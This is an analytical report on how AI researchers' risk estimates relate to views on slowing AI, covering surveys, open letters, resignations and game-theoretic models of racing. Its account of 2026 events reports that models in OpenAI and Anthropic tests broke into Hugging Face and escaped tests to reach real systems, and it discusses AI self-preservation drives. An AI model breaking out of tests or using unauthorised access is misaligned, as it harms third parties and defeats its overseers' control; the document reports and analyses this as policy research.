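No survey team appears to have published a table of P(doom) by preferred pace, but the anonymised answers that AI Impacts released from its 2023 survey could be used to make one. In that survey, 675 people answered the pace question, and almost all of them had also given a probability for an extremely bad outcome. If 38% of the 675 gave a probability of at least 10%, an analyst could compare about 257 more worried respondents with about 418 less worried ones. A gap of 8 percentage points or more between the two groups in the share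 who want slower progress would then be unlikely to be due to chance.

The published totals suggest that many researchers who see a risk of something like extinction still don't want slower progress. In the whole sample, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but only 34.7% of those asked wanted slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in the first group, 23% of researchers, or two in five of those who saw such a risk, would have preferred the current speed or a faster one. The real share is probably higher, because some people who want slower progress have other reasons. The same calculation with a higher threshold, using the 51% who gave at least a 10% chance on the question about failing to control AI, still leaves 16%.

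The totals can't show whether worry about extinction is linked to wanting slower progress. They would be the same whether nearly everyone who wanted slower progress was worried about extinction or very few were.

Two more answers from the same survey suggest why concern doesn't always lead to a demand for change. Respondents read computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 30% thought it less valuable. Many researchers evidently regard the problem as serious but not yet pressing.

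#### Two clusters of belief

The closest thing to the missing table is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. Most of the people invited had published at the NeurIPS conference, while most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended. About 10% of those invited took part.

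Field asked participants to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but did not ask for a P(doom). Participants also said when humanity should build AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible.

The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

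Participants who saw AI as a tool generally wanted AGI sooner. For example, those who wanted AGI "soon" rated the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI built. Field describes the correlation between when participants wanted AGI and how serious they thought the risk was as among the strongest in the data.

Safety researchers gave very different ratings from everyone else:

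| Statement (average rating, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
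| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

But the groups were tiny. Field's percentages imply about eight safety researchers and 14 people in industry. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the average would have risen by 0.57, so one unusual person can't explain the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated. Still, seven people, most of them from one fellowship, can't represent safety researchers as a whole.

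The last row of the table shows almost no disagreement, and people in industry were the least likely to think that safety work wastes time. Participants who wanted AGI soon were therefore generally not hostile to safety research.

Field's question is also about timing rather than pace, so someone who expects AGI to take fifty years can answer "eventually, but not soon" without wanting anyone to slow down.

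#### Familiarity with safety research

Most participants knew little about the ideas behind the concern. One of these is instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims. A system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, and almost any task is easier with more money and computing power. So even a system with a harmless goal might resist being shut down or try to gain resources. Only 21% of participants knew this concept well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" it, which makes participants seem less informed than they were.)

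Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that answer. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Of those who knew this term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

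Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. It is at least as plausible that scepticism leads people not to read the research, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Participants could also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half (51%) expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, many more than were familiar with instrumental convergence. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

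#### Belief that AGI is inevitable

The UCL results suggest that worry about AI does not always go with caution. O'Donovan and colleagues report that respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were keener than others on fast development, but were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% compared with 1%).

The worried individuals may not have wanted speed themselves, since they were only 5% of their group and the other 95% could account for all of its enthusiasm for fast development. A likely explanation is that people who expect AGI take both its benefits and its dangers more seriously than people who doubt it will arrive. The doubters' main concerns fit this explanation, as 10% of them worried most about hype, compared with 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable.

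### What worried researchers want done

Interviews can show how researchers reason from a concern about risk to a view on policy. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits, a startup and large technology companies.

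Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive faster. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than institutions could respond or researchers could understand it. Six people mentioned the concentration of power, since the first company or country to automate its AI research might gain a permanent lead.

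These are largely worries about speed, but the interviewees were split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Even supporters saw practical problems. A precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the actual danger, while a vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. One frontier company researcher expected checking compliance to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Limits would also be hard to time, because one that comes too early blocks useful work and one that comes too late has no effect.

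Almost all of them favoured transparency. Their suggestions included mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, more information for outsiders about models that companies use only internally, and continued human oversight. Those who preferred transparency often said they were too unsure about how AI would develop to set a limit in advance. Transparency would not by itself slow development, though it might help governments decide when to act.

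The figure of 20 in 25 does not describe AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found the 182 people they invited mainly through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and through contacts from a training programme in AI safety. The interviews took place before the events of 2026, which may have changed some minds about red lines. Still, the interviews show that people who agree on the danger, and even on the reasons for it, can disagree about whether to set a limit.

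### How equal risk estimates can lead to opposite policies

Well-known figures with similar estimates of the risk also disagree about pace. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a P(doom) of 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 20% for Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. It gives 10–25% for Amodei and 10–30% for Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites both Bengio's and Amodei's estimates in its case for a worldwide halt. Amodei, however, rejects a halt and leads a frontier AI company. His estimate refers to something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain such different conclusions.

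A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose somebody has to decide whether to support a one-year delay in frontier AI development. Three quantities matter, all measured in percentage points:

- *a* is the fall in the probability of catastrophe from a year's delay, for example because researchers have more time to make AI safe.
- *b* is the rise in that probability because less careful rivals gain ground during the year.
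- *c* is the cost of the delay, such as medical advances that arrive later, as a share of everything at stake.

If the probability of catastrophe without a delay is P, the probability with one is P − a + b. The delay therefore reduces the risk by a − b, and it is worth its cost when

a − b > c.

The numbers below are made up for illustration. Both researchers have a P(doom) of 10% and put the harm from delay at 0.5 points.

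| | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| P(doom) without a delay | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in risk from extra time (a) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rise in risk from rivals (b) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| P(doom) with a delay | 8.5% | 11% |
| Net fall in risk (a − b) | 1.5 | −1 |
| Cost of delay (c) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Supports the delay? | Yes | No |

The second researcher is just as worried as the first and opposes the delay because they believe it would make a catastrophe more likely.

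P(doom) affects the inequality only indirectly, by limiting how much risk a delay can remove. A very low P(doom) can therefore be enough to rule out a slowdown. For example, someone who puts P(doom) at 0.3% and the harm from a delay at the equivalent of 0.5 percentage points of risk would oppose the delay whatever they thought about rivals. A high P(doom) is not enough by itself to justify a slowdown. If researchers reasoned this way, few of those with very low estimates would support a slowdown, and those with high estimates would hold a mixture of views. P(doom) and preferred pace would then be related, but only loosely, which is consistent with the evidence so far.

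There would be exceptions, because a delay can have benefits unrelated to catastrophe. A researcher who thinks workers and schools need time to adapt might regard a slower pace as a gain in itself. For that person c is negative, and they could support a slowdown even if their P(doom) were zero.

The size of *b* depends on who else slows down. The AI Impacts question about pace has every project slow down equally, so *b* would be close to zero. If it were zero, the second researcher would be undecided, because the net benefit and the loss would both be 0.5 points. If the loss were slightly smaller, the same researcher would answer "somewhat slower" in the survey and still oppose a delay by their own country or company.

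Several disagreements among researchers concern these quantities more than P(doom). If people can always switch off a misbehaving system, as many in Field's tool cluster believe, an extra year of safety research achieves little and *a* is small. The interviewees who feared that institutions could not keep up had reason to think *a* is large. Researchers' P(doom) alone does not capture these differences, so it would be more useful to also survey how much they think a delay would change it, both if everyone slowed down and if only some did.

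### Whether fear of catastrophe causes the attitude

The correlations could have several causes. A belief that AI is dangerous may lead people to want slower progress. The pace people want could also affect their beliefs about risk, since someone who has devoted a career to building AGI has a motive to believe it will be safe. Or a person's employer, training and sense of which camp they belong to may shape both opinions.

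If beliefs about risk cause views on pace, changing those beliefs should change the views. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but two studies tested whether arguments change beliefs about risk. In one, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise concern more than the magazine article did. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, roughly 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

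Arguments seemed to have more influence at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 audience members before and after a talk by Nate Soares and a discussion in which Greg Kestin presented counterarguments. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the event, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

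This is weak evidence about AI researchers. The audience chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its average estimate beforehand was about three times the mean in the comparable AI Impacts question. The study had no control group, and one of its two authors gave the talk, so people may have felt some pressure to agree with him. Kestin and Soares also did not ask about pace. At most, the results suggest that a good presentation can sway newcomers, at least briefly, and that people who already know the arguments are harder to persuade.

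Working for a company does not seem to make researchers much more or less afraid of extinction. Grace and colleagues found the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 5%, in industry and academia, and Karanam reports that existential risk was the main worry for similar shares of the two groups. Employment may affect how researchers view other people's fears, since UCL's respondents in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. But few people in these industry samples are likely to work on frontier models, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the companies that most affect the pace of AI development.

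The 2025 interviews included people at frontier companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research and said that their employers encouraged discussion of it. Academics were more sceptical, and one PhD student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Field and colleagues heard several explanations for the divide. "Deep believers" often leave universities for frontier companies, so the companies may attract believers as much as they create them. Staff there also see unreleased systems improve. Sceptics pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do, because they have to impress investors, while academics work in a culture that rewards criticism.

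Each of these would affect how dangerous a researcher thinks AI is and, separately, how fast they want it to develop. A believer who joins a frontier company may come to see the danger as more real and also gain a salary, colleagues and a career that depend on progress. This could help explain why people who take the risk very seriously keep building the technology.

Estimates of risk also vary with training and background. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median probability of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about it more may have made them more worried, or, as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar result, they may have thought about it more because they were already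 worried. Following the same researchers over several years, especially as they join or leave frontier companies, would help show whether their fears change before or after their views on pace.

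## What researchers ask for in open letters and public statements

Unlike survey answers, open letters show what some researchers will publicly endorse. Four texts have received most of the attention, and their signatories wanted quite different things.

| Text | What signatories wanted | Whom they asked | When it would start or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories, then governments if the laboratories did not act | Starts at once, ends after at least six months |
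| Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk | Nobody in particular | No condition |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing it | Nobody by name, though only governments could impose it | Ends with scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | An international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | Work on the tools starts now, with no rule for when to use them |

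### The two texts of 2023

The signatories of the March 2023 letter wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers. Laboratories would use the time to agree on safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures, but anyone could sign, so not all of them came from AI researchers.

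No leading laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and when the six months ended, the main developers were all working on stronger models.

The Center for AI Safety published the second text, a single sentence, in May 2023. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contained no policy and committed nobody to building more slowly, so supporters of a moratorium and people running frontier companies could both agree with it. That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at a summit in Britain that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement may have helped to put the subject on their agenda.

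### Researchers who rejected the pause

Several prominent AI scientists opposed the March 2023 letter, for largely different reasons. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argued against it in an online discussion that April. LeCun thought that AI systems were still far from human-level intelligence and that governments should regulate products, not research. Ng expected a pause to delay benefits in areas such as education and health care. He also thought that only governments could realistically stop every team from training larger models, and that it would set a terrible precedent for governments to halt a technology they did not understand.

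Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of large language models, objected to the letter for a different reason. They thought it drew attention to hypothetical future minds and away from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation to make companies open about their systems and accountable for them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University likewise argued that speculation about future dangers distracted from the real risks of existing tools.

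Others refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, wanted an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs.

The argument that dangerous systems are far off is much weaker now that models do a large part of frontier research and have broken into other companies' computers. Ng's doubt about enforcement has held up better, and the 2026 signatories largely shared it, since their premise was that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier down.

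### Few company staff signed the call for a ban

The call to prohibit superintelligence attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but hardly any from people working at the leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the call, counted six current staff members at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, none of them in leadership. It counted none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The only chief executive it listed was Zhang Peng of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

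Nine months later, 1,054 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed *Pacing the Frontier*, about 70 times as many. The comparison is rough because much had happened in between, the second figure covers all of Google, and the organisers may have made very different efforts to reach staff. Even so, a gap this large suggests that the content of the request mattered, and that many employees would ask for a way to slow AI development but not for a ban.

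### The events before *Pacing the Frontier*

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. The test measured how well the models could exploit security flaws, with weaker safeguards than usual, and they had apparently concluded that Hugging Face might host the answers.

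Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. Nolan reported that the company had already notified law enforcement when OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test days later. OpenAI then deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Anthropic also announced that its models had broken out of a test and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The two announcements came about a week apart, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

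*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July. The Decoder reported that the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies.

### A request for the ability to slow down

The signatories feared that automated AI research could make capabilities advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not name a threshold or date for using the tools they asked for, or propose who should decide when to use them.

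Some news coverage misreported the request as a demand for an immediate slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7, described staff as urging the government to slow the pace of development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

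A person can consistently sign and still oppose slowing down today. Let *p* be the chance that a slowdown becomes worthwhile later, *g* the net benefit of having one if it does, and *m* the cost of building the tools, including the chance that somebody misuses them. Supporting the tools makes sense when

p × g > m.

Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that a slowdown will be needed, and thinks it would then cut catastrophic risk by 2 percentage points. The tools are worth 0.4 points to that person, who should sign if they put *m* at 0.1. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic reasoned similarly in a comment on the statement. Hadfield did not consider the pace dangerous yet but thought it might become so within a couple of years, and called the option to slow down "a no-brainer".

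The argument depends on *m* being small, and some signatories doubted that it was. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Drago still signed, hoping for a better design and believing that a mechanism invented in a crisis would probably be bad. Someone who shared Drago's concern but didn't expect a better design would have had a good reason not to sign.

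### Who signed

The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July gives the number of signatories at each of the four largest employers:

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others | 18 | 2% |

Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive and several co-founders had signed. Google's share is low given its far larger workforce, though most of its employees do not work on frontier AI. The other employers included Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon, so xAI and all the Chinese developers combined can account for only a handful of signatories. The request for international coordination therefore came almost entirely from employees of four American companies.

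The signatories include many chief scientists, safety specialists and engineers who train models, but also recruiters, salespeople and a lawyer, so the total is best read as a count of employees rather than researchers.

### What signatories wrote

Seventy signatories, about 6% of the total, had left a public comment by 28 July. Their views ranged from urgent support for a slowdown to considerable doubt about the idea.

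David Clyde, who works on the initial training of models at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw nothing to lose from a collective slowdown. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Carroll also thought it would be hard to build the necessary trust at short notice.

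Other signatories wanted the option but hoped not to use it. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, described pacing as "a heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that could do more harm than good if badly designed. She wanted any framework to rest on measurable risks rather than arbitrary thresholds. Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported the goal but thought the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.

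A few researchers wanted something different. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean devoting a larger share of research and development to safety rather than reducing the total. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, wanted binding regulation and listed risks to jobs, democratic institutions and the environment. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who opposed rules that entrench large companies and was wary of how any government might use the technology, gave a "conflicted endorsement". Lauren Deason of Meta supported international cooperation partly to establish what the "ability to deliberately pace" AI would mean.

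People who write comments probably feel more strongly than those who only sign, so these 70 aren't a reliable basis for estimating how many signatories held each view. They do show that people who favored incompatible policies could both sign. If the government had proposed a slowdown the following week, Clyde might well have welcomed it and Moore might have opposed it.

### Resignations and testimonies

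On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he urged other staff to rethink their work.

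Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), other colleagues called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and soon afterwards published his own proposal for pacing.

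Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all signed *Pacing the Frontier* six weeks earlier. Coxon then left the industry, Hubinger stayed to work on safety, and Amodei continued to run the company. They seem to have disagreed less about the danger than about how to respond to it.

Later that month, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video testimonies from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on them, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Participants also said the companies celebrated people who built new models more than those who urged caution.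 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, wanted the companies to slow down.

The videos give names and reasons, which surveys cannot do. But Palisade gathered them to help worried insiders reach the public, so they are not evidence of how common such worry is. Nanda and Ceron Uribe had also signed the July statement, so adding the videos to the signatures would count some people twice.

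David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and had also signed, then resigned too. In early October, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. In late November, at least 24 people at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that researchers could not control the most advanced models, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026). Some added that executives did not grasp the scale of the risk. These sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many had already spoken out under their own names.

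### Scepticism about the warnings of 2026

Computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. He also pointed out that such alarms are not new, recalling a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. That forecast was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust insiders' predictions about timing but a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, since models now do much of the work the engineer expected them to take over.

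A more common charge is that the warnings are advertising. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* reported in June 2026 that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or presenting its products as dangerously powerful. Anthropic filed to go public days before it raised the idea of a slowdown. Axios acknowledged that warnings from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development sound like hypocrisy or marketing, but added that their staff see new models weeks before the public does.

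The charge is plausible for executives but hard to apply to Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. A sincere forecast can still be wrong, and The Next Web pointed out that many serious researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure. Some put it at practically zero because they do not expect AI to make the leap in capability that he fears.

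Huamani reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also opposed a coordinated slowdown. But Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement.

### What a signature can show

A signature shows that one person was willing to support a particular text in public. If 500 of a company's 5,000 employees sign, at least 10% were willing to do so. The other 90% may include people who disagreed, agreed but were afraid to sign, wanted something stronger or never saw the text. Surveys have the same problem with people who don't respond, but a survey team knows whom it invited. The organisers of an open letter usually don't, and they don't count refusals.

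Pressure from employers can raise or lower the number of signatures. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* carried little risk at Anthropic or OpenAI, since both companies had endorsed it, and some people may have signed because their managers had. Still, 267 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names from the public list, perhaps because they feared their employer's reaction or wanted to avoid attention.

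Some employees had reason to be careful about speaking publicly. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites an estimate that more than 500 former OpenAI employees had exit agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they ever criticised the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would not enforce these terms. On 1 October 2026, it announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. All three worked on safety and had signed the July statement. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed the grounds for their dismissal and wrote that it had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They did not claim that OpenAI had fired them for signing, and this alone is unlikely to be the reason, since 394 of its employees had signed by then. But the firings could make staff less willing to sign the next letter,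 so fewer signatures would not necessarily mean that fewer staff were concerned.

Leading researchers also have unusual power over their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that companies compete for them with pay packages of up to hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI employees told Curi that they had helped to move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions mainly to what it was seeing in its own technology. Whichever account is right, a letter can affect a company's policy even if only a small minority sign it, as long as the company cannot easily replace those who do.

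### A pledge to stop work if others do

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a step between signing an open letter and resigning. Signing a letter is easy for most people, while resigning is a major sacrifice and leaves the employer free to hire a replacement. Under the proposal, each researcher would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

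The plan would begin with a survey asking employees whether they would accept any version of the pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. If enough were interested, a secure website would collect pledges from people who gave their real names and proved where they worked. It would publish only a running total for each company, without identifying the company, and would reveal the names once the condition was met. Even without a walkout, the totals would indicate how many people were willing to make a personal sacrifice.

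The proposal's author had not carried out either stage, could not lead the project and invited others to take it over. It is unclear whether anyone has.

The totals would be easier to interpret than signatures, because the pledge specifies an action and removes the fear of stopping alone. They could still overstate commitment, because people give up little by pledging if they doubt that the pledge will take effect. Someone who promises to stop for six months but sees only a 2% chance that the condition will be met expects to lose less than four days of work.

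This is difficult because every company must take part. The proposal names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. With N set at 100, it would have failed even if everyone on the July list had taken the pledge, since only 62 of them worked at Meta and at most 18 at xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek combined. A much lower N would be easier to reach, but a company could probably carry on without so few people.

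The proposal also faces practical obstacles. Employees might lose their jobs, and foreign staff in the United States on some work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff in China might face worse consequences. Every method of checking a work address carries some risk that the employer will find out. One reader also objected that progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that companies still need their researchers, but conceded that the time in which a walkout would have a major effect may be running out and will shorten as AI systems take over more of the work.

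## How competition creates pressure to cut safety

A pledge to stop work only if others stop makes sense if stopping alone would achieve little. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers more than one answer, depending on how dangerous developers think racing is.

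### Why developers who fear an accident may still race

Suppose two developers each decide whether to slow down or race. If only one races, it wins a prize of 10 and the other gets 0. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. A disaster would leave both with nothing, and racing makes a disaster more likely. The chance of avoiding it is 95% if both slow down, 80% if one races and 70% if both race. These numbers are made up for illustration.

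Multiplying each prize by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the expected payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4.75, 4.75 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3.5, 3.5 |

If A expects B to slow down, A can get 4.75 by slowing down too or 8 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets nothing by slowing down and 3.5 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B. So they both race, and the chance of a disaster is 30%. If they had both slowed down, the chance would have been 5%, and each would have had an expected payoff of 4.75 instead of 3.5.

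A developer who speeds up gets all of the advantage and bears only part of the harm, so both have a reason to speed up even though they judge the danger correctly and still care about it. If both are slowing down and A speeds up, A gains 3.25 and B loses 4.75.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a best choice whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both chose differently. In July 2026, Axios used the term to describe the AI laboratories' position. Trust can't solve the problem, because even if A is certain that B will slow down, A still gets 8 by racing and only 4.75 by slowing down. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising whoever races. In this example, a penalty of more than 3.5 would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other developer did.

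### How greater danger changes the game

Now suppose both developers think racing is far more dangerous. They still put the chance of avoiding disaster at 95% if both slow down, but at only 40% if one races and 30% if both do.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4.75, 4.75 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A should slow down if it expects B to slow down, because 4.75 is more than 4, but should race if it expects B to race, because 1.5 is more than 0. Mutual slowing and mutual racing are now both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together but can each catch a hare alone.

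In a stag hunt, the outcome depends on how much the developers trust each other. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4.75*p* from slowing down and 4*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. So two developers who both want to slow down, and know this about each other, may still race if each is only 60% sure that the other will slow down.

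Beliefs about risk therefore change what coordination has to achieve. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties large enough to outweigh the advantage of racing. In the stag hunt, it mainly has to convince each developer that the other is really slowing down. Checks on compliance help catch cheats in the prisoner's dilemma and reassure honest developers in the stag hunt. With these prizes, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance that a lone racer avoids disaster falls below 47.5%, because racing alone is then worth less than 4.75.

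The developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A believes the original figures and B believes the more alarming ones. A will race whatever B does, and B can predict this. B then gets 0 by slowing down and 1.5 by racing, so it races too, despite believing that this leaves only a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. Persuading B of the danger therefore doesn't prevent the race unless A also changes its mind or faces a penalty.

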